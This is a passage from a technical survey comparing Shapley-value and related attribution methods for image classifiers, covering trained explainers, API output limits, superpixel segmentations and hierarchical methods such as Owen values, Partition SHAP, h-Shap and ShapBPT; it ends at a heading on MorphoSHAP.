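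Before each comparison, the method adds the same amount to every patch's value so that the values have the correct total. If they add up to 0.60 but should add up to 0.80, each value increases by about 0.001. As with KernelSHAP, a correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

KernelSHAP took 30 to 60 minutes per image, and up to two hours with a stricter stopping rule, while the trained explainer took about a hundredth of a second. Training the explainer took about 19 hours for the ImageNet classes and 60 hours for the X-rays. In 19 hours, KernelSHAP could explain 19 to 38 photographs, so a trained explainer makes sense for a large collection but not for a few disputed predictions. This estimate leaves out the time to fine-tune the surrogate.

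The explainer's speed also comes with some loss of accuracy. On 100 photographs, its values had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with those from a very long KernelSHAP run. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs to reach the same accuracy. On the deletion score, where lower is better, KernelSHAP scored 0.589 when run until its estimates settled, compared with 0.691 for the explainer. The slower calculation may be worthwhile when a decision depends on a few patches.

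Full access also makes gradients available. In the same tests, Integrated Gradients took about 1.2 seconds per photograph for all ten classes and needed no training. But it still needs a reference image, and its values generally differ from Shapley values.

### Newer trained explainers

Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, criticise ViT Shapley for fitting probabilities with squared error, which can produce impossible probabilities such as −0.05. Their explainer gives each patch one number for when it is visible and one for when it is hidden. It adds up the number that applies to each patch and turns the sum into a probability, which training brings close to the surrogate's.

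Salvage's method predicts probabilities better than an additive fit, but Shapley values for a probability are by definition the result of a weighted least-squares additive fit. That fit can have the right coefficients even if it predicts an impossible probability, such as −0.05, for one coalition. Salvage gives each patch two numbers and uses their difference as its attribution. With two classes, if the patches affect the log-odds without interacting, a perfect Salvage fit gives the Shapley values for the log-odds. If they interact, the attributions may not match the Shapley values for either the log-odds or the probability.

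With this kind of explainer, the owner has three networks: the original classifier, the surrogate and the explainer. Fan, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, object that the explainer interprets the surrogate instead of the original classifier. Naouar and colleagues also acknowledge that a separate explainer only approximates the classifier and may disagree with it, especially on images unlike the training data. They suggest using the explainer as the classifier, so that the prediction comes from the same numbers as the explanation.

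Fan and colleagues build this into the training. Their network returns a number for each patch and class, and the logit for a class is the sum of its numbers over all patches. Training rewards correct classification. It also hides random patches and requires the numbers from the complete image to predict the logit for the image with those patches hidden.

On ImageNet, a version of the transformer ViT-B with built-in explanations reached an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 75.0% for the standard version. The same change raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.3% to 76.3% but required about 60% more computation. Built-in explanations therefore don't have to reduce accuracy. The gains may have come from extra training, though, because the modified networks started from trained weights and were then trained further.

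Fan and colleagues also report that hiding the pixels ranked most important reduced their transformer's confidence by an average of 0.803, compared with 0.676 for ViT Shapley's ranking on an ordinary ViT-B. Because the classifiers differ, and one had been trained on partial images, the difference between the figures can't be attributed to the quality of the explanations alone.

The numbers add up to the logit by construction, but this alone doesn't make them Shapley values. Attention mixes information from all the patches, so the network could assign credit for a dog's head to a patch of grass and still get the right sum. Only the training on hidden patches discourages this, and only imperfectly. The method also explains only the newly trained network, so a company that keeps using its old classifier would still have no explanation for it.

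*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) presents AutoGnothi, which avoids this last problem by adding a small side network to a transformer. The side network estimates the Shapley values without changing the original predictions, and one run produces both the prediction and the estimates. AutoGnothi outperformed an explainer made by fine-tuning all of the model's parameters. The side network has to learn its estimates, however, so they can be inaccurate even though the predictions are unchanged. In the paper's title, "black-box" means that the transformers are hard to interpret, but a user with only an inference API could not attach the side network.

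### What the returned scores contain

What an API user can calculate from repainted images depends on the output.

| The API returns | What the user can calculate |
|---|---|
| A probability for every class | Log-odds for each class and the difference between any two logits |
| The five highest probabilities | The same for the listed classes, and an upper bound for the others |
| Only the top label | Whether the class won |

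The same change in logits changes a probability less when the probability is close to 0 or 1. With two classes, raising the difference between their logits from 2 to 4 increases the probability by 0.101, from 0.881 to 0.982. Raising it from 6 to 8 increases the probability by only 0.002. An API user who works with probabilities could conclude that a component hardly matters when the classifier is already confident, even though the component changes the logits just as much.

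Converting probabilities to log-odds undoes the compression if the API reports enough digits. Rounded to three decimals, the probabilities for log-odds of 6 and 8 become 0.998 and 1.000. A reported 0.998 could mean log-odds anywhere between 5.99 and 6.50, and 1.000 could mean anything above 7.60. The user then knows that the component added at least 1.10 to the log-odds, but can't put an upper limit on the increase.

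An API user can't recover the individual logits even from exact probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model's owner explains the raw logit for "dog" and the API user explains the log-odds of "dog". A component that raises all logits equally then gets credit in the owner's explanation but not in the API user's. The two explanations can be compared if both use the log-odds, or if both use the difference between the same two logits.

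An API that returns only the top five classes omits more information. If "dog" drops off the list for an altered image, its exact probability is unknown, but it can't exceed that of the fifth class. If the probabilities of all classes sum to one, it also can't exceed one minus the sum of the five listed probabilities. For listed probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04, this second limit lowers the maximum from 0.04 to 0.01.

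In the earlier example with a dog's head, body and background, the score was 0.10 for both the empty image and the background alone. Suppose the API leaves "dog" off the list for both images, and the user knows only that each score is between 0 and 0.12.

| Component | Value with all scores | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| Body | 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Background | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

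The ranking is still certain, but the background's value could be almost zero or nearly twice the true one. Replacing the missing scores with zero would give 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05, but hide the uncertainty. On the log-odds scale, the ranges would have no finite limits, because a probability between 0 and 0.12 can have log-odds as low as minus infinity. A user with a truncated list should therefore use probabilities and report ranges.

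Truncation also prevents some searches from starting. MoXI begins with an empty image and tests which single patch raises the score most. With only one patch visible, "dog" may be missing from all 196 lists, leaving no scores to compare. Removing patches from the intact image works better because the class starts on the list. Sumiyasu and colleagues needed a median of 10 removals to change the classifier's answer. Testing every remaining patch at each of 10 steps takes 1,915 images, which an owner can process in large batches but an API user may have to send one by one.

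### Resizing and cropping

An API user often doesn't know how the service preprocesses an image. Suppose the user divides a 224-pixel square image into 16-pixel patches to match a transformer's grid. The service then enlarges the image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, a common sequence for ImageNet models.

The enlarged patches are about 18.3 pixels wide, so they no longer fit the network's patch grid. Hiding an enlarged patch that is not at the border now changes four of the network's patches. Only the four enlarged patches at the centre of the image still each cover a whole network patch. The model's owner, running the same experiment, would remove exactly one token each time.

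The crop has a larger effect at the edges. It cuts off 14 of the original pixels on each side, so a border patch keeps only 2 of its 16 columns or rows. The patch can then get a value close to zero because most of it never reaches the network. To detect this, the user can paint a thin frame along the image's border and widen it inward until the returned score changes. Larger components reduce the error, since misalignment affects only their edges.

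A service can also change its model between requests. Scores from before and after the change belong to different games, but the Shapley formula would still combine them with no sign of an error. Resending the intact image at regular intervals takes few extra requests and can reveal many such changes.

### A comparison on one transformer

None of these studies calculates Shapley values for the same transformer both with full access and with only an API's output. The closest evidence is the test of ViT-S with black pixels and dropped tokens, and the comparison of removal methods on ViT-Base. These experiments show that the removal method changes predictions for partly hidden images, and that the changes grow as more of the image is removed. They didn't measure how often the most important component would change.

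Someone with full access to a model could test how an API's restrictions change Shapley explanations by imitating the API. Grouping the image patches into 16 blocks makes exact calculation possible, and the restrictions can be added one at a time.

| Removal | Score | New model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped tokens | Log-odds | 65,536 |
| Dropped tokens | Probability | None |
| Grey pixels | Probability | 65,536 |
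| Grey pixels | Top five only | None |
| Grey pixels, then resizing and cropping | Top five only | 65,536 |

Each row differs from the one above it in one way, so any change in the block ranking would have a known cause. The whole comparison takes 196,608 runs per photograph, fewer than KernelSHAP needed to converge for one image with 196 patches.

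## Experiments with different superpixel segmentations

Both model owners and API users have to choose how to divide the image into components. With a fixed fill, the Shapley values of any segmentation that covers the whole image add up to the same total, f(x) − f(r). The segmentation determines how that total is split among the components and which parts of the image get their own value.

### How the algorithms group pixels

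SLIC grows superpixels of similar size around evenly spaced centres. Quickshift instead estimates how densely other pixels cluster around each pixel, in colour and position together, and links the pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. It then cuts every link longer than a set maximum, and each group of pixels still connected forms a superpixel. Raising the maximum gives fewer, larger superpixels, but the user can't choose the exact number.

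Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts from single pixels and merges neighbouring regions. It merges two regions if the smallest difference across their border is no larger than the variation inside each region plus k divided by that region's number of pixels, where k is a constant. A larger k gives larger regions. The algorithm also merges regions below a minimum size into a neighbour, but region sizes can still differ greatly within one image.

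Compact watershed treats the image as a landscape in which strong colour changes are ridges, and floods it from a set of markers. The number of markers sets the number of regions. With a compactness setting, the region a pixel joins also depends on its distance from the marker, which keeps the regions similar in size. A square grid gives full control over the number and size of regions.

Segment Anything (SAM) is a neural network trained to outline objects and their parts. Users can change how densely it searches an image and the minimum confidence score for keeping an outline, but the number of regions depends largely on the image.

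*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) compares SLIC and Felzenszwalb's algorithm on the same photographs, with both set to return similar numbers of superpixels. SLIC cut the sea around a ship into a rough grid, while Felzenszwalb's algorithm used many superpixels on the background and on details such as a car's door handle. The paper's own method clusters the classifier's internal activations, so it groups pixels that the network processes similarly. In a photograph of a person beside a car, it put the person in the same region as the wheels. The classifier had no class for people, so this may reflect what the network had learned. But a Shapley explanation that used this region could not separate the person's effect on the score from that of the wheels. The method also requires full access to the model.

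### Blood cells

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner and colleagues tested four segmentation algorithms on a ResNet-50 that detected malaria in images of blood cells. They used 85 correctly classified images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection. They compared LIME's highest-ranked superpixel with the area people had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

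| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Tuning raised Quickshift's score by 0.37, about four times the remaining gap between it and compact watershed. The settings therefore mattered more here than the choice between these two algorithms. The researchers tuned every method to maximise the coefficient they reported, so the scores may overstate how well the methods would do on new images.

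The coefficient also depends on how large the superpixel is relative to the parasite. If a parasite fills a quarter of the superpixel around it, the coefficient is 0.25 even when LIME ranks the right superpixel first. Small, compact superpixels suit a small parasite, but Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features.

### Text and page layout

Telnoff and colleagues, in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 to classify scanned pages and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They replaced hidden regions with black. They compared superpixels with grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. To measure stability, they repeated each explanation with new random samples and calculated the rank correlation between runs.

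| Components | Correlation between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one component | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores, but a plain grid that cut through the text gave the most stable explanations, probably because it had only 16 components. When the researchers kept the text boxes and divided the rest of the page into finer grids, from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

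The last two rows use the same text boxes, but one also treats the rest of the page as a component, which lowered the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. That component can be painted black, whereas the rest of the page presumably stays visible when only the boxes are components. Text boxes may therefore score well partly because they leave the rest of the page white.

The segmentation also affected whether analysts could find a known shortcut, the identification codes on many pages that reveal the page's class. Of 60 pages checked, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merged the code with its surroundings. Sampling error may also have contributed, since SLIC produced at least 71 regions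 on one page and its rankings were less stable.

### Which LIME results apply to Shapley values

If a component contains both an identification code and blank paper, neither LIME nor a Shapley explanation can give the code its own value. The number of components also affects the stability of sampled Shapley values, but exact values don't vary between runs, however many components there are.

The scores in the document study are harder to transfer to Shapley explanations, because its version of LIME showed or hid each region with equal probability. With 100 regions, about 96% of the images sampled this way have between 40 and 60 visible. The Shapley formula gives coalitions of those sizes only 21% of the total weight. LIME's distance weights barely correct this, since an image with 45 hidden regions counts only about twice as much as one with 55. A segmentation that works well when half the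 page is visible could work less well when almost all of it is hidden.

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested LIME and SHAP with the same segmentations. They divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs into either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC superpixels with 49 centres, and explained the predictions of three convolutional networks. They hid regions by fading them towards the mean ImageNet colour, most strongly at each region's centre. The quality score was in effect the insertion score minus the deletion score.

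| Method | 7 × 7 grid | SLIC with 49 centres |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 |

Switching from the grid to SLIC improved both methods by more than the difference between them. This is the best evidence here that the benefit of following image content does not depend on LIME's weighting. One weakness is that the published formula for SHAP multiplies each equation by the KernelSHAP weight before squaring the error, which effectively squares the weight. If the code does the same, the results aren't exact Shapley values, even with every coalition included.

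The number of random images run through the model affected SHAP's score more than the segmentation did. Across the segmentations, the score rose from 6.8 with 50 images to 22.3 with 400. Fifty images are barely enough to estimate 49 coefficients.

### Quickshift and SLIC with sampled Shapley values

Hasić (2025), in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, reports sampled Shapley values for superpixels from both algorithms.

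| Network | Insertion, Quickshift | Insertion, SLIC | Deletion, Quickshift | Deletion, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 20.9 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.3 | 80.7 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 16.9 | 20.5 |

Quickshift did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but it came last with default settings on blood cells and had by far the lowest insertion score on documents. Neither algorithm is therefore a safe default for every type of image. The paper does not give the number of superpixels or the fill for this test, so the difference could come from the size of the regions rather than their borders.

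Hasić also used similarity between superpixels to save computing time. His method, CorrSHAP, turns each superpixel into a vector of centred pixel values and measures the cosine similarity of every pair. To find a superpixel's Shapley value, it varies only that superpixel and those whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold. If there are four similar superpixels, it runs 32 combinations, however many superpixels the image has. On ResNet-50 with Quickshift, this reduced the time per explanation from 25 seconds to about half a second. On all four networks, the insertion and deletion scores stayed within two points of those from ordinary sampling.

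The shortcut assumes that superpixels that look alike are the ones that interact. This may not hold, since two patches of sky may not interact at all, and a dog's eye and ear may matter most in combination even though they look different. The values also need not add up to the total, because each comes from its own small game.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares SHAP without segmentation, with axis-aligned rectangles (AA-SHAP), with SLIC superpixels, and with its own hierarchy of semantic regions. Its example maps look clearest with the semantic regions, and the paper describes the rectangles as too coarse and the SLIC maps as scattered. The clearer maps are weak evidence in favor of semantic regions, because object-shaped components make any map look tidy.

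### Regions from Segment Anything

Trained segmenters produce components that people can name, such as "train" or "head". *DSEG-LIME* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) added data-driven segmentation to LIME. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used SAM's regions as the players in Shapley explanations.

Sampling with the original ResNet-50 took more than 24 hours per image, so they trained a small surrogate network for each image. The surrogate takes a list of visible regions as input and reuses the final layer of ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the method had an insertion score of 83.4, compared with 76.6 for LIME and 64.5 for KernelSHAP, both with superpixels. The deletion scores were 23.8, 25.3 and 26.6, respectively.

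SAM's regions can't account for all of this improvement. LIME and KernelSHAP both use superpixels, yet their insertion scores differ by 12 points, more than the 7-point gap between LIME and the new method. In a separate test with SAM's regions, replacing the surrogate with a linear model lowered the insertion score from 81.8 to 78.1. Keeping the surrogate but not the shared final layer lowered it to 50.4. Measuring the effect of the regions alone would require running the same surrogate and sampling method on superpixels.

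*Understanding Image Classification Prediction with Any Segment Explanation* (Hasić and Krivić, 2025) presents a successor, Any Segment Explanation. Instead of Shapley sampling, it measures how much the score rises when a region appears alone and how much it drops when the region is removed from the intact image, then ranks regions by the sum. Hasić and Krivić report an insertion score of 91.1 and a deletion score of 9.0 on ResNet-50, at 1.6 seconds per image instead of 60.

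This shortcut can equal the Shapley value. In the dog example, adding the head alone raises the model's output by 0.40, and removing it from the intact image lowers the output by 0.60. The average, 0.50, is the head's Shapley value. The averages for the body and background also equal their Shapley values. This holds for regions that don't overlap whenever no interaction involves more than two of them. Computing the values for 14 regions then takes 30 model runs instead of 16,384. With a three-way interaction, the average gives each region half of the interaction, while the Shapley value gives each a third.

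SAM's regions need preparation before they can serve as components because they can leave part of the image uncovered and can overlap. If the uncovered pixels always stay visible, they can't receive a value, and the total of the Shapley values is no longer measured from the fully hidden image. Any Segment Explanation therefore combines these pixels into one extra region. *LCE* (2024), which adapts the approach to ultrasound images, discards the smaller of two regions if they overlap by more than 90%. For the remaining overlaps, the analyst needs a rule for pixels that belong to both a visible and a hidden region.

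Better regions don't solve the problem of choosing a reference value either. In an example from *LCE*, the classifier gave a completely black image a 96% probability of showing a benign tumour. If black is the reference value, the Shapley values for "benign" can add up to at most 0.04, however well the regions fit the tumour.

A mask that follows an object's outline can make the object harder to hide, because the silhouette remains visible. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, tested this on models that answer questions about photographs. With GPT-4o, the relevant object ranked first in 57.6% of cases when masks followed the outline. The rate was 53.2% with rectangular masks, which left no silhouette but also covered neighbouring objects, and 60.6% with rectangles that did not cover the neighbours. Image classifiers may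 respond differently.

### Why large regions can get large values

If every pixel adds the same amount to the score, whatever else is visible, a component that covers 60% of the image gets 60% of the total, although its pixels matter no more than any others. Larger components therefore tend to get larger values, though a large component can still have a value of zero if the classifier ignores it.

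Goldshmidt found that hiding the largest object reduced the similarity between the model's original and new answers by 23.7 points on average. When PixelSHAP used exact outlines, hiding the object it ranked first reduced the similarity by 20.7 to 24.8 points, depending on the model. Yet the largest object was the relevant one in only 23% of cases, compared with 49% to 60% for PixelSHAP's choice. A large change in output can therefore reflect how much of the picture is hidden.

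Dividing each Shapley value by its component's area corrects for size but changes what the value means. The areas of the dog's three components in the table are invented.

| Component | Share of image | Shapley value | Value per 1% of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10% | 0.50 | 0.0500 |
| Body | 30% | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| Background | 60% | 0.05 | 0.0008 |
| Sum | 100% | 0.80 | 0.0592 |

The last column no longer adds up to the change in score, 0.80, unless each entry is multiplied by its component's area. Values per area suit heat maps, because the total colour in a component then matches its Shapley value, but they are less suitable for ranking components. For example, a tag on the dog's collar that covered 0.1% of the image and had a value of 0.01 would have 0.10 per 1% of the image and rank above the head.

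Component size can also distort insertion scores. Suppose a dog is one of ten components, covers 60% of the image and raises the classifier's score from 0 to 1 by itself. The insertion score for the same explanation is 0.95 if the horizontal axis measures the fraction of components inserted, but 0.70 if it measures the fraction of pixels. Comparisons between a few large objects and many small superpixels should therefore use the fraction of pixels.

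### Separating borders, number and area

Changing the segmentation algorithm usually changes the borders, number and sizes of the components together. The average area always changes with the number of components, because it is the area of the image divided by that number. But an analyst can keep one region fixed while dividing the rest of the image more finely.

| Effect | Keep the same | Change |
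|---|---|---|
| Borders | Number, shapes and areas | SLIC's division of the photograph, or the mirror image of that division |
| Number | One region and its outline | Divide the rest into 5, 9 or 13 components |
| Area | Number of components | Equal rectangles, or one large rectangle placed at many random positions among smaller ones |

The photograph, network, class, score and fill should stay the same across segmentations. If each segmentation has 14 components or fewer, the analyst can calculate its Shapley values exactly.

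An analyst could mirror the segmentation but not the photograph. This keeps the shape and area of every superpixel, but the borders no longer match the content. The object should be off-centre, because a mirrored segmentation might still fit a centred object. The superpixels in the two segmentations don't correspond, so the analyst could compare the segmentations' insertion and deletion scores, measuring both by the number of pixels changed and using the same fill.

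In the test of the number of components, the fixed region has a Shapley value in every segmentation, so these values are directly comparable. Any change in them comes from interactions among three or more components. In the test of component area, averaging over many random positions keeps the large rectangle from always covering the most important part of the image.

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) offers a practical way to control superpixel area in a photograph with a known object. The user outlines the object, and the software calculates how many superpixels to place inside and outside the outline so that they are all about the same size. An object that covers a fifth of the image would get 3 of 15 superpixels. Doubling both numbers halves the size of every superpixel, and none of them cross the outline. The manual outline also helps where Quickshift fails, as with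 zebra stripes, noisy images and partly covered objects.

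## Nested regions and shapes as components

In the segmentations described so far, no component contains another. But a photograph also has structure at several scales, such as an eye within a head within a dog, so some methods arrange regions in a tree, with the whole image at the top and smaller regions below it. A tree reduces the number of model runs because the calculation can treat distant parts of the image as single blocks, but it can also change how much credit each region gets.

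### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen published the Owen value in 1977 for games whose players belong to fixed groups. It averages only over the orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively, whereas the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

In an invented example, a photograph shows an engine, a carriage and rails, and the score is the classifier's probability for "train". The score is 0 when the engine is hidden, 0.90 when all three components are visible, and 0.30 when the engine is visible with at most one other component. The analyst groups the engine with the carriage and leaves the rails on their own.

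| Order | Engine | Carriage | Rails | Does the Owen value use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, carriage, rails | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Carriage, engine, rails | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Rails, engine, carriage | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Rails, carriage, engine | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Engine, rails, carriage | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | No |
| Carriage, rails, engine | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
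| **Shapley value** | **0.50** | **0.20** | **0.20** | |
| **Owen value** | **0.45** | **0.15** | **0.30** | |

Both sets of values add up to 0.90. The carriage and the rails have the same effect in every coalition, so their Shapley values are equal, but the rails' Owen value is twice the carriage's. If the analyst grouped the carriage with the rails instead, the engine would get 0.60 and the other two 0.15 each. The Owen value therefore does not preserve symmetry between components in different groups.

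The difference comes from interactions among three or more components. The Owen value splits each interaction equally among the groups involved, then splits each group's share among its members that take part. In the dog photograph, no interaction involves more than two components, so the Owen and Shapley values are the same however the analyst groups the head, body and background. In the earlier example where the classifier needs the background and all k pieces of an object, the background's Shapley value falls as k grows, but its Owen value stays at 0.5 if the k pieces form a group.

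Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the Owen value of component i as

Σ 1/[m · C(m−1, h)] · 1/[t · C(t−1, s)] · [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)],

where m is the number of groups and t is the number of components in i's group. The sum runs over every choice of h other groups, whose components together form Q, and every set S of s other components from i's own group. If six components form groups of two, three and one, the value of a component in the group of two requires eight differences in score. Its Shapley value requires 32.

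*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* also gives a theoretical argument for the Owen value, but it misapplies the null player property. It argues that neighbouring pixels can make any single pixel redundant, so the property would assign about zero to every pixel of a region that the classifier needs. The property applies only to a pixel that does not change the score in any coalition. If the region matters, restoring its pixels one by one must change the score at some point, so they cannot all be null players. The Owen value also has this property, so it has no advantage here. A better reason to use it is that it needs fewer model runs.

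### Partition SHAP's rectangles

The SHAP software package includes an explainer, often called Partition SHAP, that applies the Owen value to a tree of rectangles.

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and the fully hidden one. The difference is the value of the whole image.
2. Cut the image in half across its longer side and run the classifier on each half alone. The value of the left half is its average contribution with the right half hidden and with it visible.
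3. Cut a half in two and measure each quarter's contribution in the same way, once with the opposite half hidden and once with it visible.
4. Keep splitting the region with the largest value until the runs are used up, then divide each remaining region's value evenly among its pixels.

Each split takes two new runs for every combination of visible and hidden blocks outside the region, and the number of combinations doubles with each level. Rashid and colleagues show that the number of runs for a balanced tree with d levels grows as 4ᵈ. Such a tree has 2ᵈ regions at the bottom, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. Splitting a 224×224-pixel image into single pixels would take more than a billion runs. With 1,000 runs, a balanced tree can reach only 32 regions, so the software mainly splits the regions that look most important.

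This strategy can miss regions with mixed evidence. Suppose one half of a rectangle raises the score by 0.40, the other half lowers it by 0.40, and the halves don't interact. The rectangle's value is zero, so the software may never split it to find the two effects.

The position of the cuts also affects credit. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 only when three patches are all present. If the first cut leaves one patch on the right and two on the left, the patch on the right gets 0.50 and the other two get 0.25 each. Cropping the photograph slightly differently could leave one patch on the left and two on the right, so that the left patch gets 0.50 instead, even if the classifier responded to the patches in the same way.

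### h-Shap's search of quadrants

Teneggi and colleagues designed h-Shap for images in which a small object determines the label, such as one infected cell in a blood smear. The method calculates exact Shapley values for four large regions, then divides the regions with high values into smaller ones and repeats the calculation.

1. Divide the image into quadrants, run all 16 coalitions and calculate the four Shapley values.
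2. Discard every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold, such as zero.
3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with everything outside that quadrant hidden.
4. Stop at a chosen minimum size and give all the regions found an equal share of the credit.

The search is exact if the classifier returns 1 whenever at least one visible piece contains the object and 0 otherwise. Each of the k pieces that contain the object then has a Shapley value of 1/k, and every other piece has a value of zero. A quadrant with a value of zero contains no relevant pieces, so the search can discard it without missing any.

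Under this assumption, h-Shap needs at most 16k log₄(n) runs to search n pieces, k of which are relevant. The table compares this limit for one relevant piece with the number of runs needed for a complete, balanced Partition SHAP tree.

| Pieces | All coalitions | Balanced Partition SHAP tree | h-Shap, one relevant piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 172 | 32 |
| 64 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2,732 | 48 |
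| 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ | 699,052 | 80 |

The saving depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose a dog's head and body lie in different quadrants, and the classifier recognises the dog only when both are visible. In the first round, each of the two quadrants gets a Shapley value of 0.50. In the second, h-Shap examines the head's quadrant with the body hidden, so all 16 scores are zero. The same happens in the body's quadrant, so the search ends without finding anything. An object cut by the boundary between quadrants can cause the same problem.

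Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that the object can fall between quadrants and suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results. They also found that the maps failed when the minimum patch size was too small. The malaria classifier could not recognise a cell from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so no single patch could produce a positive score. A larger minimum size avoids this but makes the map coarser. If the smallest patches contain 16 pixels, the proven minimum for the cosine similarity between h-Shap's map and the pixels' exact Shapley values is 0.25, or higher if the object fills more than a sixteenth of the image.

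Three experiments tested the method on problems that suit it.

- **Crosses.** A small convolutional network detected whether an image of 100 by 120 pixels contained a cross among other shapes, with over 99% accuracy. The researchers explained 300 images with one cross and 300 with six.
- **Malaria.** ResNet-18 detected one stage of the parasite in blood smears of 1200 by 1600 pixels, also with over 99% accuracy. The explanations covered 112 correctly classified positive images.
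- **Traffic lights.** ResNet-18 detected green lights in street photographs of 960 by 1280 pixels, with about 95% accuracy. The explanations covered 300 images.

In each experiment, h-Shap located the known object more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Unlike those methods, it did just as well with one cross as with six. These results make h-Shap a strong choice for finding small, self-contained objects, but they provide little evidence of how it performs on photographs in which several parts or the background contribute to the score.

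h-Shap is also poorly suited to showing evidence against a class, because it discards quadrants with negative values. Its equal shares show where the relevant pieces are but can't rank them.

### ShapBPT's regions of similar colour

Rashid and colleagues kept the Owen calculation from Partition SHAP but replaced the rectangles with regions that follow the image's content. Their method, ShapBPT, uses a binary partition tree, a structure developed for image compression and segmentation, and builds it from the bottom up.

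1. Start with every pixel as its own region.
2. For each pair of neighbouring regions, calculate the distance colour range² × area × √perimeter. All three quantities describe the region that the pair would form, and the squared colour range is summed over red, green and blue.
3. Merge the pair with the smallest distance.
4. Update the distances and repeat until one region covers the whole image.

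Doubling the colour range quadruples the distance, while doubling the area only doubles it. Regions of uniform colour therefore tend to merge early, and the area term helps keep the tree balanced. The explanation starts at the top of the tree and reverses the merges, splitting the regions with the largest values first. If an object has a clear outline, a few splits may separate it from the background, whereas rectangles need many cuts to approximate a curve.

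Comparing ShapBPT with Partition SHAP at the same number of runs is a good test of the components, because both methods divide the score the same way. Rashid and colleagues did this with 100, 500 and 1,000 runs per image. Their seven automated experiments used 274 to 621 images each and covered ResNet-50, two vision transformers, an object detector, a face classifier, a system that finds defects in hazelnuts, and an artificial model.

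Across these experiments, ShapBPT had better average scores than Partition SHAP on insertion, deletion and overlap with the marked object. Even with 100 runs, it outperformed most of the other methods. Its advantage was less consistent on ResNet-50, where the rectangles had a slightly better insertion score but a worse deletion score. On the transformer SwinViT, ShapBPT had the best score on every measure.

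The artificial model returned the share of the object's pixels that remained visible. Pixels did not interact in this model, so the exact Shapley value was the same for every object pixel and zero for every background pixel, regardless of the tree. Any error came from regions that still mixed object and background when the runs ended. ShapBPT did better than the rectangles at every budget, which shows that it found object outlines with fewer splits. A real classifier may rely on part of the object or on the background, so this result doesn't show that outlines are the best components for explaining a real classifier.

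A separate test of the distance formula used 100 photographs and 100 runs per image. Dropping colour reduced the best overlap with the object by 24.4%, while dropping the perimeter reduced it by 3.8%. Colour is therefore the most useful criterion, but it can fail when an object resembles its background, because the tree then joins parts of both early and only splits far down the tree can separate them.

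O-Shap uses the classifier's scores to build the tree. It finds small regions with an edge detector, has the classifier score each one with all other pixels set to a mean value, and merges neighbours with similar scores. The choice of reference value therefore affects the components as well.

On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, *O-Shap* reports a mean overlap with the object's outline of 0.338 for its own method, 0.278 for ordinary SHAP and 0.225 for h-Shap. When measured with bounding boxes, O-Shap scored lowest at 0.471, compared with 0.494 for h-Shap and 0.615 for ordinary SHAP. On ResNet-50, h-Shap took 0.48 seconds per image and O-Shap took 2.52.

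The theoretical case for O-Shap's merging rule is weaker. The paper's proof assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores. It therefore does not cover parts that each score close to zero alone but much higher together, as a dog's eye and nose could.

### MorphoSHAP's nested shapes

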